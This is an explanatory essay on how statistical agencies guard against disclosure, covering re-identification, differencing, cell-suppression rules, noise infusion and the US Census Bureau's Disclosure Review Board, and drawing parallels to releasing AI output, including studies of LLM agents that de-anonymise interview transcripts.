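# What statistical agencies' disclosure review teaches about releasing AI output

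## How a published number can give a person away

Statistical disclosure control means reviewing figures drawn from confidential records, and altering or withholding some of them, so that nobody can learn a confidential fact about a particular person or organisation from the published figures. National statistical agencies have done this for about a century. In the 1920s, specialists at the US Census Bureau checked business tables by eye before printing and removed any number that seemed suspicious, according to the bureau's history, *Census Confidentiality and Privacy: 1790–2002*. Written rules, review boards, software and mathematical guarantees came later.

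AI developers now have a version of the same problem. A model trained on medical notes can reproduce parts of them. A company that publishes figures on how people use its chatbot is publishing statistics about private conversations, and an assistant with access to an office's files can tell one employee something that only another is allowed to know. Who or what should check such output for confidential facts, and what can AI developers learn from institutions that have checked their own releases for decades? The parallel is imperfect because an agency has traditionally reviewed a fixed product once, at release. Lin and Slavković's *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice* describes a setting in which people and software keep querying, linking and reusing data afterwards, so the risk builds up over time. But the ways a number can expose someone have not changed much,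 and simple arithmetic can show most of them.

### Records, tables and cells

An agency stores the data it collects as microdata, a file with one record per person, household or firm. It computes tables from that file, and each number in a table is called a cell. Some tables count people, such as the widowed men under 30 in one district. Others add up a quantity, such as the turnover of all the bakeries in a region. Agencies also release some microdata files, after removing names and addresses and blurring other details. According to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European agencies, a disclosure occurs when someone uses released data to recognise another person or organisation or learn something new about them.

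Take an invented village in which 40 people have jobs, and suppose that the agency publishes this table of their wages:

| Occupation | Workers | Average wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 21 | 24,000 | 504,000 |
| Shops and trades | 18 | 27,000 | 486,000 |
| Medicine | 1 | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| All | 40 | 27,150 | 1,086,000 |

The table contains no names, but everyone in the village knows its only doctor, so they can read off her wage, the highest in the village. Matching the third row to her is identity disclosure, and learning from it that she makes 96,000 is attribute disclosure. A second doctor would protect her only partly. The neighbours would see only the sum of the two wages, but each doctor could subtract her own to find the other's.

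The same situation occurs in real tables. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* gives an example from the 2001 UK census in *Frequency tables*, its chapter on tables of counts. An area of 184 people had just one man in his fifties, one man aged 85 or over and one woman aged 60 to 64. Another table broke the residents down by health. Without disclosure control, anyone living there could have learned that the oldest man was in poor health and had a limiting long-term illness.

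A table can also reveal something about a person when nobody in it is unique. If all six married people in an area work full time, a reader who knows that a neighbour is married can tell from the zero in the part-time column that she works full time. The chapter calls this group attribute disclosure and considers it much neglected. The worst episode in the Census Bureau's history was similar. In 1942 its staff gave the War Department tabulations of Japanese Americans on the west coast, down to census tracts and city blocks, and the government used them to round people up for internment. Kenneth Prewitt, the Bureau's director, acknowledged this in 2000 and said the record was unclear on whether staff had also unlawfully revealed individual records. He said that later safeguards, including disclosure control, ruled out a repeat. Rules aimed at cells of one or two people could hardly do that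 alone, since a large count on a block is just as useful to someone looking for a whole group.

Inferential disclosure is harder to define. A glossary from the American Statistical Association says it occurs when released data let someone determine a person's characteristic more accurately than would otherwise have been possible. Suppose a national table shows that nearly all rural doctors earn between 90,000 and 100,000. A reader can then make a good guess at the village doctor's pay, even if the doctor never returned a form. Taken literally, the definition would count most useful statistics as disclosures, because finding such patterns is the reason for collecting data. *Measuring Risk*, a guide to protecting microdata, says that disclosure control for such files generally does not address inference, because researchers get the files to make inferences, and inferences of this kind predict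 the behaviour of groups. The distinction is sound up to a point, but it weakens as predictions become more accurate, and a person whose income a neighbour has guessed to within a few per cent may not care which kind of disclosure took place.

### Subtracting one table from another

Suppose the agency notices the problem and blanks out the doctor's row. A reader can still work it out from the remaining figures, since 1,086,000 less 504,000 less 486,000 is 96,000. To protect her, the agency has to blank out another figure too.

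The danger is harder to notice when it comes from two tables that each look harmless. Suppose the agency publishes only the total row of the wage table, which shows 40 workers earning 1,086,000 in total. Some months later, for a study of pensions, it publishes a total from the same records for workers under 65, which comes to 39 people and 1,053,000. Neither figure describes a small group. But subtracting one from the other leaves a single worker aged 65 or over who earns 33,000, and people in the village know that this is the baker. This technique is called differencing. Whenever two published groups differ by exactly one member, the difference between their exact totals is that member's value, however large the groups are.

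This can happen by accident. *Frequency tables* gives the example of an agency that redraws its district boundaries between censuses and then publishes the same data for both sets of boundaries. One version of a district has 55 women who live alone and work more than 30 hours a week, and the other has 54, so the sliver of land between the two boundaries contains one such woman. Inconsistent categories can also isolate a person. If one table shows six men working under 20 hours and another shows seven working under 25, one man works between 20 and 24. This is one reason most agencies keep to standard classifications and resist requests for slightly different ones.

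A reviewer cannot tell whether a number is safe by looking at that number alone, because the risk depends on everything else the agency has released, or will release, from the same records. Two Census Bureau officials, Abowd and Hawes (2023), argue in *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* that agencies long followed a "release and forget" model, in which they reviewed each product once and kept no running account of the risk across products. Specialists knew of this weakness from the 1970s on, but mostly judged that the simplicity of the rules justified accepting it. With enough tables and computing power, though, the same kind of arithmetic can be used for reconstruction, which means working back from published tables to the individual records behind them. The Bureau has done this to its own 2010 census.

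### Why removing names is not enough

The table didn't name the doctor, but the neighbours knew who it was. Most disclosures likewise happen when someone uses outside information to put a name to confidential data in a release. With microdata, the link is often a few ordinary details. A file of hospital visits might list each patient's ZIP code, sex and date of birth, and a public list might give the same three details next to a name. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that these three details alone single out about 87% of the US population. The estimate is plausible because there are about 29,000 birth dates in eighty years, and so 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex, which is more than the number of people in most ZIP codes.

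The link does not have to look like an identifier, either. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to signed reviews on the film site IMDb, using only a few films per person. For a long time such work took structured data or a patient investigator, which protected most people in practice. That protection is gone, at least for people who write about themselves at any length. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The researchers point out that people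 who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, so the share would be lower among users who are. The low cost matters more than the exact share, since the agent did in minutes what a skilled investigator could have done with the same clues.

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has already run into this problem with a release of its own. In December 2025 it published 1,250 interviews about AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to be describing published work and had an AI agent search the web for that work. The agent traced six of the interviews to a specific publication, in some cases a thesis with a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of raw transcripts, and that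 the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That agreement may settle the question of consent, but Anthropic was also conceding that the redaction would not keep participants anonymous.

The danger depends a good deal on who is in the data. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%; scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish. Wen and Li then built 822 artificial interviews around real people with a public web presence, and the five best AI configurations named the right person in nearly half of them. Masking the names of people, places and organisations did little. In a sample of transcripts whose subjects AI agents could identify before masking, at least one agent could still identify the person in 85.3% afterwards. Everyone in the test had posted about themselves under a known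 identity, so although the result is a fair guide to what masking achieves for findable people, it doesn't reliably show how many people are findable.

A reviewer therefore has to judge a release against information outside the agency that nobody can list in full. Some agencies hire or assign people to attack their own products. Abowd and Hawes regard such tests as useful but short-lived, because each one relies on assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and computers that go out of date while the release stays unchanged.

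### The duty to protect and the duty to publish

In the United States, the central rule is section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code. According to the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, it bars officials from using census answers for anything but statistics, and from publishing anything "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. Employees swear a lifelong oath of secrecy, and those who wrongfully disclose such data face up to five years in prison, a fine, or both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

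From 1790 to 1840, the law required US census takers to post the returns in two of the most important places in each district so that neighbours could correct mistakes. In 1910 Congress first prohibited publishing data that might identify a business, and it extended the ban to individuals for the 1930 census. Agencies also have a practical reason to promise confidentiality and to be seen keeping that promise, because people who doubt it stop answering.

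Section 9 treats whether data can be identified as a yes-or-no matter. Abowd and Hawes think this is the basic mistake in most confidentiality law. Any statistic computed from confidential records adds at least a slight risk, and a 2003 result in computer science shows that enough sufficiently accurate answers will always reveal the records. An agency that interpreted its duty as zero risk could publish nothing. But in 44 U.S.C. § 3563, Congress requires each statistical agency to "produce and disseminate relevant and timely statistical information" as well as to protect the people who supplied it.

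Statisticians usually describe a tradeoff between risk and utility, meaning how well a release serves the analyses people want it for. The options range from releasing nothing to releasing the original file. The agency sets the most risk it will tolerate, then looks for the most useful release within that limit. Abowd and Hawes argue that the tradeoff involves three things: accuracy, confidentiality, and the amount of detail published. An agency can fully achieve any two if it gives up enough of the third. In the village, it could publish only an exact average for all 40 workers, which is accurate and safe but of little use to anyone studying rural doctors. It could publish exact wages by occupation, age and sex, which would expose the doctor. Or it could publish all those cells with random errors added, but then nobody could trust the doctor's figure, even people with a good reason to want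 it.

Abowd and Hawes defended the Census Bureau's use of random error, but their opponents face the same choice. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that binds the Bureau, puts accuracy first and forbids adding noise. The Bureau acknowledges in its explanation for data users, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), that the permitted methods can mean less detail, especially for small places and small groups.

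The methods fall into four families. Coarsening means publishing less detail, by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. If the agency had rounded both village totals to the nearest 10,000, subtraction would have shown only that the baker's wage was between 30,000 and 50,000. Suppression means withholding a number, along with any others from which a reader could work it out. Noise infusion means making random changes to records or results. The Bureau includes swapping records between areas and most synthetic data in this family. Differential privacy adds a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can alter the output. Restricted access means leaving the data intact but admitting only vetted researchers, who work in a secure environment and may take out only results that a reviewer has approved.

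## Rules of thumb for tables: thresholds, dominance and suppression

Every five years the US Census Bureau takes an Economic Census and publishes tables of sales, payroll and other amounts by industry and place. These tables are harder to protect than counts of people, because a few large firms often account for most of a cell and everyone in the trade knows which firms they are. The Bureau has to hide how much each firm sold, but it does not treat the number of establishments in a cell as confidential and may publish that number even where it withholds the sales. A competitor in the same cell is best placed to work out another firm's sales, because it can subtract its own from the total. If the cell contains only two firms, the result is exactly what the other firm sold.

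In its 1930 census of retail and wholesale trade, the Census Bureau generally published figures only for industries with at least three establishments in a state, according to McKenna (2019), *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance*. It withheld some of those figures too, where one establishment was so large that the total would have roughly revealed its business. Agencies have since turned both ideas into formulas.

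### When a cell is unsafe

Under a minimum-count rule, or threshold rule, the agency withholds any cell with fewer than a set number of contributors. Three is the smallest threshold that stops one firm from working out a rival's exact figure, because subtracting its own sales from the total leaves the sum of two others. A threshold of five guards against collusion, since three firms could pool their figures and still learn only the sum of the other two. Some US agencies require three and others five, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005). Similar thresholds apply to results that researchers take out of secure environments.

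A threshold rule counts the firms in a cell but ignores their size. Suppose a region has five breweries. Alder sells 100 million a year, Birch sells 40 million, and three small breweries together sell 8 million, which makes 148 million in total. The cell passes a threshold of five firms, but Birch can subtract its own 40 million from the published total and conclude that Alder sold at most 108 million.

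A dominance rule, or (n,k) rule, deals with size. The agency withholds the cell if the n largest firms contribute more than k per cent of the total. Writing x₁, x₂ and so on for the firms' figures from largest to smallest, and T for the total, the condition is

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × T.

Dominance rules exist because when one firm dominates a cell, the total is a good estimate of that firm's figure. Agencies commonly set n, the number of largest firms counted, at 1 or 2. A (1,75) rule would allow the brewery cell because Alder has 67.6% of the total, but a (2,85) rule would block it because Alder and Birch together have 94.6%.

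Dominance is only a rough guide to how closely a competitor can estimate a rival's sales. The p-percent rule measures this directly. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the committee's report, derives it from an assumption about what firms know beforehand, namely that each can guess another's figure to within 100%. Birch therefore knows only that the small breweries sold somewhere between 0 and 16. It subtracts its own 40 and its guess for the small breweries from 148, and what remains is its estimate for Alder. Any error in that estimate comes from the guess, so it can be at most 8. If the agency sets p at 10, nobody should be able to get within 10% of Alder's sales, which is 10 million. Since 8 is less than 10, the cell is sensitive. In general, the agency withholds a cell if

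x₃ + x₄ + … + x_N < (p/100) × x₁,

where N is the number of firms.

The agency only needs to check how closely the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's sales, because no other single firm can subtract as much when estimating Alder's sales, and Alder's figure needs the widest margin. An agency that fears collusion can also leave the colluding firms' sales out of the sum on the left. With fewer than three firms, that sum is zero, so the p-percent rule includes a threshold of three. The pq rule, a variant, allows for better-informed competitors. If Birch could already guess the small breweries' sales to within 50%, its error would be at most 4, and the agency would compare 4 with 10.

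The rules can give conflicting results for cells with the same total. The last column of this table shows a region where the two largest breweries sell 70 million each.

| Rule | Withhold the cell if | Sales of 100, 40 and 8 | Sales of 70, 70 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 5 | it has fewer than 5 firms | publish | publish |
| (1,75) dominance | the largest firm has over 75% | publish (67.6%) | publish (47.3%) |
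| (2,85) dominance | the two largest have over 85% | withhold (94.6%) | withhold (94.6%) |
| p-percent, p = 10 | the small firms' sales are below 10% of the largest firm's | withhold (8 < 10) | publish (8 > 7) |

*Methods for Tabular Data* accepts all these rules as mathematically sound but prefers the p-percent and pq rules, partly because they protect cells more consistently than a single dominance rule. The Census Bureau switched from dominance to p-percent in 2002. Ireland's statistics office covers the minimum-count, dominance and p-percent rules in its guide, *CSO Guidance on Tabular SDC* by Linehan and Dineen.

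### Why one blank is not enough

Deciding that a cell is unsafe is the easy part. Suppose the agency wants to publish this table of sales, in millions, with the figure for breweries in the North withheld.

| | Breweries | Bakeries | Dairies | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 148 | 90 | 62 | 300 |
| Centre | 70 | 120 | 110 | 300 |
| South | 82 | 140 | 178 | 400 |
| All | 300 | 350 | 350 | 1,000 |

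As with the doctor's wage, blanking only the 148 is not enough, since readers can recover it from the row as 300 − 90 − 62. Blanking the northern bakeries as well does not help, because readers can recover the 90 from the bakery column as 350 − 120 − 140, and then the 148 from the row. To keep the totals, the agency has to blank at least four cells that form the corners of a rectangle, such as the breweries and bakeries of both the North and the Centre. Statisticians call the unsafe cell a primary suppression and the other three, which are blanked only to protect it, complementary suppressions.

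An outsider can still compute a range for the four blanks. If the missing northern brewery figure is b, then the northern bakeries sold 238 − b (from the northern row), the central breweries sold 218 − b (from the brewery column), and the central bakeries sold b − 28 (from the bakery column). Sales cannot be negative, so b lies between 28 and 218. Birch can now conclude only that Alder sold at most 178, which is much less useful to it than 108.

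The agency must choose companion cells with large enough values, and an empty cell gives no protection. If the northern bakeries had sold only 1 million, the row total would show that the breweries sold at most 149 million. Birch would then know that Alder sold at most 109 million, which is within 10% of the true figure, so the blanks would not have protected Alder.

For larger tables, software treats every row and column total as an equation and uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest and largest value each blank could take. An audit then compares this range with the protection the cell needs. Checking only the pattern of blanks can miss a disclosure. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives an invented table of 16 cells, six of them sensitive, in which an agency has blanked nine cells, with at least two in every row and column that has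 any. Adding two rows and subtracting two columns still reveals one of the sensitive cells exactly. Blanking a different set of nine cells would protect all six.

The Economic Census needs such patterns on a large scale. Wang (2015), in a Census Bureau talk, reported about a million primary suppressions in each of 18 sectors. The tables overlap, so a cell blanked in one must stay blank in the others, and a company with several establishments needs protection for its combined sales as well as for each site. McKenna describes decades of compromises between speed and safety. For the 1992 census, the Bureau used a fast method that could leave three-way tables underprotected, and staff added more blanks by hand where a cell was still too exposed. Its later software reduced both missing and unnecessary blanks, but in 2019 McKenna thought perfect solutions might never be found for so much data.

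The best choice of blanks is partly a matter of judgement. Software that minimises the total value hidden tends to blank many small cells, while software that minimises the number of blanks may hide a large cell that many people want. The software also usually protects sensitive cells one at a time, so blanks chosen early can turn out to be unnecessary.

### Where the numbers come from, and whether to publish them

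The threshold of three comes from simple arithmetic, but the other numbers are judgements about how much protection is enough. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology says that agencies choose a threshold based on how sensitive the information is and how much protection it needs, and that the threshold can be much higher than five. Some agencies write special rules for their own data. The committee's report describes a Social Security Administration ban on tables from which a reader could place someone's age within five years, earnings within $1,000 or benefits within $50. British guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), allows different solutions for different datasets.

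A single percentage margin for all firms is hard to defend. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, compare an ice-cream shop that has three employees with Disneyland Resort in California, which publicly reports about 36,000. A margin of 10% puts the shop between 2.7 and 3.3 employees, which is no protection. For Disneyland, 10% is thousands of people, far more uncertainty than the company's own rounded figure leaves. Webb and colleagues would make the margin grow with the square root of a firm's size. One version puts the shop between 1.5 and 5 employees and gives Disneyland a margin of about 190 either way. These ranges better match what outsiders can learn by other means, although somebody still has to choose how wide they should be.

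Many agencies say which rule they use but keep n, k or p secret. *Methods for Tabular Data* recommends this and gives an example to show why. Suppose p is 20, and the software has chosen blanks that leave a cell of 100 with exactly 20% uncertainty on each side. An outsider who solves the equations gets a range of 80 to 120. If they also know that p is 20, they can infer that the cell is 100, and may then be able to fill in other blanks by subtraction.

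Knowing p can help an outsider work out a suppressed value, but only if the blanks give exactly the required protection. In the brewery table, the range runs from 28 to 218 around a true value of 148, and knowing p would not tell an outsider where in that range the true value lies. Secrecy also prevents firms from judging how much protection they have been promised, and outside statisticians from testing whether it is adequate. Lin and Slavković argue for transparency because analysts can't properly account for the uncertainty that protection adds to data unless they know how the agency protected the data. Keeping p secret may be worthwhile as an extra precaution, but an agency shouldn't release a table that would become unsafe if p leaked, particularly since the best-documented attack on suppressed business data did not use p.

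### What suppression misses, and what it costs

That attack was on the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes jobs and pay by industry and county. Holan, Toth and colleagues used the fact that the same cells appear every quarter (*Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality*, 2008, a preprint of their 2010 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*). A cell suppressed in one quarter often has published figures for the quarters before and after, as well as a published annual total that includes it.

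The researchers treated each withheld figure as missing data. They assumed that an industry's wages drift gradually from quarter to quarter, then repeatedly drew plausible values for the blanks, forcing every draw to agree with all the published totals. This took a few minutes on a laptop. They tried the method on 11 sets of series using only public data, and staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the estimates with the true figures. In six sets, more than a fifth of the estimates were within 1% of the truth. In three sets, every estimate was within 5%. The method did badly where the agency had withheld long stretches. In one set, with two years missing at the end, only a tenth of the estimates were within 10%.

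Eleven sets are a small sample, and the percentages cover complementary blanks as well as sensitive cells. An accurate estimate of a complementary blank is not in itself a disclosure, although it can help to uncover the cell that the blank protects. Still, the result undermines the usual audit, which calculates the range of values that the table's totals allow but not which of those values are likely. Even when the range is wide, a firm's competitors will have a good idea of the likely values from last quarter's figures.

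Webb and colleagues similarly criticize suppression for guarding only against an attacker who does algebra on the published tables and knows nothing else. They also note that the wage data have 54 separate owners, including the states, which can each publish their own figures. One state's release, combined with the federal one, could undo the protection of another state's data.

Readers lose a great deal of information in exchange for this limited protection. According to Webb and colleagues, about 60% of the 3.6 million statistics in the Quarterly Census are withheld. The losses are greatest in detailed tables, which people often need for local decisions. *A New Threat to Economic Data*, from the think tank EIG, gives the example of someone who wants to open a brewery in a small county and may decide against it because the number of brewery workers there is withheld. Agencies can reduce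 the loss by publishing a range instead of a blank, or by asking the firms in a cell for written permission to publish. However, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology considers permissions practical mainly for small surveys with few sensitive cells.

### Changing each firm's figures instead

In *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data* (1998), Evans, Zayatz and Slanta of the Census Bureau proposed changing firms' figures before adding them up, so that the agency would no longer have to choose which cells to leave blank. The agency first decides at random whether to push a company's figures up or down. It then gives each of the company's establishments a random multiplier, close to 1.1 for up or 0.9 for down. (The 10% is for illustration, and the agency would keep the real percentage secret.) All of a company's establishments move in the same direction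 because otherwise the changes could cancel out and leave its combined sales almost exact. The agency uses the same multipliers for every table, so a cell that appears in two tables has the same value in both.

The method works because changes to individual firms' values average out in large cells but not in cells dominated by one firm. Evans and colleagues give the example of a cell with firms of 10,000, 300 and 200. Multipliers of 1.11, 0.89 and 1.12 change its total by 10.4%, nearly all of it from the dominant firm. The same multipliers change the total by only 3.6% when the firms are 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000. Upward and downward changes are equally likely, so the method adds no systematic bias.

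Evans and colleagues tested the noise method 1,000 times on a table of companies' research spending with 77 non-empty cells. Suppression would have withheld 23 cells: 11 sensitive cells and 12 complementary cells that protect them. With the noise added, ten of the 11 sensitive cells changed by at least 7% on average. The 12 complementary cells changed by an average of 2.8%, so the agency could have published them in usable form. The researchers would still have left the sensitive cells blank, with a flag to warn readers that any value they worked out by subtraction was unreliable.

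No multiplier in the test fell between 0.9 and 1.1, so a cell with a single establishment was certain to change by at least 10%. A cell with several firms can change by less. If the agency raises Alder's sales by 10% and lowers all the other breweries' by 10%, the published total is 153.2 instead of 148. If Birch then subtracts its own 40 and correctly guesses 8 for the small breweries, it gets 105.2 for Alder, which is closer than the p-percent rule would allow. Had the agency raised everyone's figures by 10%, Birch would have got 114.8. Birch cannot tell which of these happened unless it knows the multipliers, so Alder's protection depends on keeping them secret. Webb and colleagues also cite a later evaluation that found this kind of noise protects small cells too little and noticeably distorts large totals.

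Evans and colleagues acknowledged that some firms might resent having to answer carefully if they knew the agency would alter their answers. They also thought suppression might appear to offer more protection, because a firm alone in its cell would see a D instead of a number that readers could take for an estimate of its sales. The Bureau still adopted noise for some products, including County Business Patterns, its annual local business tables, and kept suppression as the main protection for the Economic Census, according to the Data Rescue Project's *The Government Just Banned Math (only mildly hyperbolic)*. The Department of Commerce's 2026 order rules out noise for both. It makes coarsening the preferred method and permits suppression as a last resort, which could bring what Quinterno, in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, calls "cascading data gaps".

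## The Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board

Suppression only protects firms if staff apply it correctly and consistently. In the early 1990s, staff in the Census Bureau's economic divisions did neither, according to McKenna's *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board* (2019). Most of them decided by hand which cells to suppress, using different methods and rules. When researchers developing new suppression software talked to them, nobody wanted to change anything. McKenna and Haubach (2019), in *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, consider it practically impossible to choose complementary suppressions correctly by hand, except in very small, unrelated tables with very few sensitive cells.

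In 1981 the Bureau had set up a Microdata Review Panel, whose members came mostly from the population census and the household surveys. It reviewed only microdata. The panel met once a month and could take three meetings to decide on a file. Members served until they changed jobs, retired or died, and they liked to joke that they should have black robes and gavels. The panel left almost no documents, so McKenna's account relies on her memories and those of colleagues. Divisions protected their tables too, but no committee checked them before publication.

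Then a panel member discovered that census staff were about to publish tables with six dimensions for small areas. A table of occupations in the invented village shows only that there is one doctor. If the table also divides people by age, sex, marital status, income and household size, the cell that contains the doctor gives all six facts about her and is effectively her record. The panel wanted to review the tables as microdata, but the census staff replied that tables were not the panel's responsibility. The Bureau's executives had to settle the dispute, and the staff published tables with fewer dimensions.

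In 1995 the Bureau replaced the panel with a Disclosure Review Board with authority over every data product. The Board's rules for custom tables generally allow no more than three or four dimensions. But limiting each table does not control what many tables reveal together. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) concludes that the Bureau could not reuse its 2010 rules in 2020.

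### From the division to the board

A transport agency might pay the Bureau for a table of how people in each county travel to work, by occupation. According to *Challenges Facing the Disclosure Review Board at Census* (Wisniewski and Newman, 2016), the division that makes the table first applies the standard protections. It replaces every count from 1 to 7 with 4 and rounds larger counts to the nearest multiple of 5. It may also have to withhold cells based on fewer than three survey respondents, which might remove most of the table for a place like Loving County, Texas, which had 112 residents in 2015.

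In a microdata file, any identified area must have at least 100,000 people, and each published category, such as an occupation, must have at least 10,000 people nationwide. The Bureau also topcodes amounts such as income, replacing the highest values with a single code that must cover at least the top 0.5 percent of cases.

Next, the division's disclosure avoidance officer submits the survey questionnaire, a memo to the board's chair, outlines of the tables or a description of the file, and a checklist. On the checklist, the division reports how detailed the geography is, which protections it has used and whether anyone could match the data to outside sources. *Disclosure Review* (Zayatz, 2007), a Bureau standard, also requires the division to list similar data that the Bureau or others have released, and to explain what has changed since the previous year. Those requirements are the board's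 main defence against differencing, although they depend on the staff knowing what other data has been released. (Zayatz, now named McKenna, chaired the board from 2002 to 2016 and co-wrote the 1998 paper on adding noise to business data.)

The standard advises divisions to apply one to two months before they want to publish. The board usually meets weekly and can approve a product, approve it with changes or refuse it. Two-thirds of the members must be present, and any decision needs six votes out of nine, so if only six attend, they must all agree. Members can vote by email on a repeat request that differs only in the year of the data.

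After the ruling, the officer fills in a second checklist to confirm that the division has applied the protections correctly and made any changes the board asked for. The division can publish only once the officer has signed. If the board refuses a product, the division can appeal in writing, first to the board itself and then to the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP), though appeals are rare. DSEP is a group of associate directors that dates from 2001 and later chose the privacy-loss budget for the 2020 census.

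### Who sits on the board

In 2000 the board had nine voting members, according to Scheuren, Hoy and colleagues (2000), in *Panel on Disclosure Review Boards of Federal Agencies*. Three were permanent: the chair, the Bureau's main disclosure researcher and someone from the policy office. The other six came from the directorates that produce the data, and usually served three years. Of these six, three worked on business statistics, two on household surveys and one on the population census.

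The board's voting members include staff from the programmes that want to publish. McKenna thinks the board could not function without them, because they know how their surveys select people, how staff edit the answers and fill gaps, what else the division plans to release and who uses the data. A statistician who sees only the table may miss all of this. Programme staff can also bring in better methods. In 1998 a board member from the economic side asked the confidentiality researchers to test adding noise to data from the Commodity Flow Survey, which covers shipments of goods. The tests went well, and the board and the tax authority, whose records the Bureau uses, approved noise as an alternative to suppression for the first time.

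The board's independence is limited, though. All its members work for the Bureau, and the research centre that develops the protection methods also runs the board. In 2019 programme staff still held six voting seats on the nine-member board, enough to approve a release even if every researcher and policy official objected. They would have to act together, however, and someone who works on business tables has little reason to take risks for a household survey. The appeals process is less independent. In 2000 appeals went to five executives, three of whom ran the household surveys, the business statistics and the population census.

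The National Center for Health Statistics, another federal agency, divided the power differently. Its board had five regular members, joined by a programme's representative only when they reviewed that programme's file. The board sent its conclusions to a confidentiality officer, who made the final decision. This keeps the programmes further from the decision, but makes it depend heavily on how well one official resists pressure.

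An internal board can refuse a request from a division but not an order from the department above it, so the Disclosure Review Board must carry out the Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise, whatever its members think of it. The board now has 12 members, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), and issued its first rules under the order in July 2026. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticises the order for overriding the agencies' technical expertise and reports no known precedent for it.

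### A file that parents could have decoded

The board's best-documented refusal involved the Survey of Program Dynamics, a new survey that kept following families from an earlier one, as Congress had required in the 1996 welfare reform. It had one questionnaire about the whole household and another that 12- to 17-year-olds filled in themselves. The second included questions about sex, alcohol and drugs, and the Bureau had promised the teenagers to keep their answers confidential.

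Staff wanted to publish both the household part and the teenager part as microdata. But the two files shared some variables, so anyone could have linked a teenager's record to the household's record. A stranger would still have had to work out which household it was, but a parent who already knew the household's answers could have found the family's record and then read their child's answers.

The board refused to release the file publicly. The staff who had worked on the teenagers' survey were unhappy, and the board took the dispute to the Bureau's executives, who decided to make the file available only in the Research Data Centers, secure facilities for approved researchers. McKenna recalls "a great disappointment for many people", but the decision let researchers use the answers while preventing parents from looking them up. Removing the shared variables would also have broken the link,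 but it would have separated the teenagers' answers from the family circumstances that the survey was meant to study.

The case shows that the risks a reviewer finds depend heavily on whom the reviewer imagines as the attacker. The usual tests involve an outsider with a public list of names, but here the danger came from someone who knew nearly everything about the household and wanted one more fact.

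In 1997 the Bureau had a similar problem that no review of publications could have caught. An interviewer for the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which questions the same households repeatedly, spoke to a husband because his wife was out. To save time, staff reminded him of her earlier answers, as was common practice, and he learned from them that she had been married before. The Bureau responded with a policy on what interviewers may reveal within a household. After the two cases it also rewrote the confidentiality statement for its household surveys and censuses to explain that it cannot protect members of a household from one another. The new statement was more accurate, but it did not increase privacy within households.

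### Attacking its own files

The Bureau has also tested some of its products by trying to identify people in them. For microdata, staff link records with rare combinations of details to an outside dataset that includes names, then check the matches against the real identities, which outsiders don't have. They do this check because many matches are wrong. For example, a survey may include only one 45-year-old widowed dentist from an area where three others live but didn't take part.

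Summer interns made a few attempts to re-identify people in the early 1990s and found nothing of substance. Later studies of the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), the American Housing Survey and the American Community Survey (ACS), the Bureau's large annual household survey, were more productive. SIPP is a natural target because each new interview adds details that could identify a person. Staff test tables by trying to combine cells from several of them into the record of one person or household. They did this with ACS commuting tables that state transport officials had paid for.

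McKenna and Haubach report that recent studies found particular variables, or combinations of them, that could be used to identify people. The Bureau added noise to those variables, merged their categories or dropped them from some tables. The ordinary rules had missed the problem, which is good evidence that the studies were worthwhile. But the Bureau does not release the results, so outsiders can't tell how many people its staff identified or whether the changes were enough.

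### When staff apply the protection wrongly

In 2010 the board told a division to add a small amount of random noise to one variable for some respondents. The programmer assigned to the job, whom McKenna describes as "probably the best at the Census Bureau at the time", added systematic noise instead. Random noise largely cancels out in an average, but systematic noise can push values in the same direction and make the average wrong however many people it covers. A few users noticed something wrong, and the Bureau quickly took the data down, fixed them and republished them.

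The board had made a reasonable decision, but nobody was assigned to check that the division carried it out. Rulings often went straight to programmers, who were not statisticians. In 2011, with DSEP's approval, the board began recruiting disclosure avoidance officers, who check the protected data before release. The second checklist, which they complete after the ruling, is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

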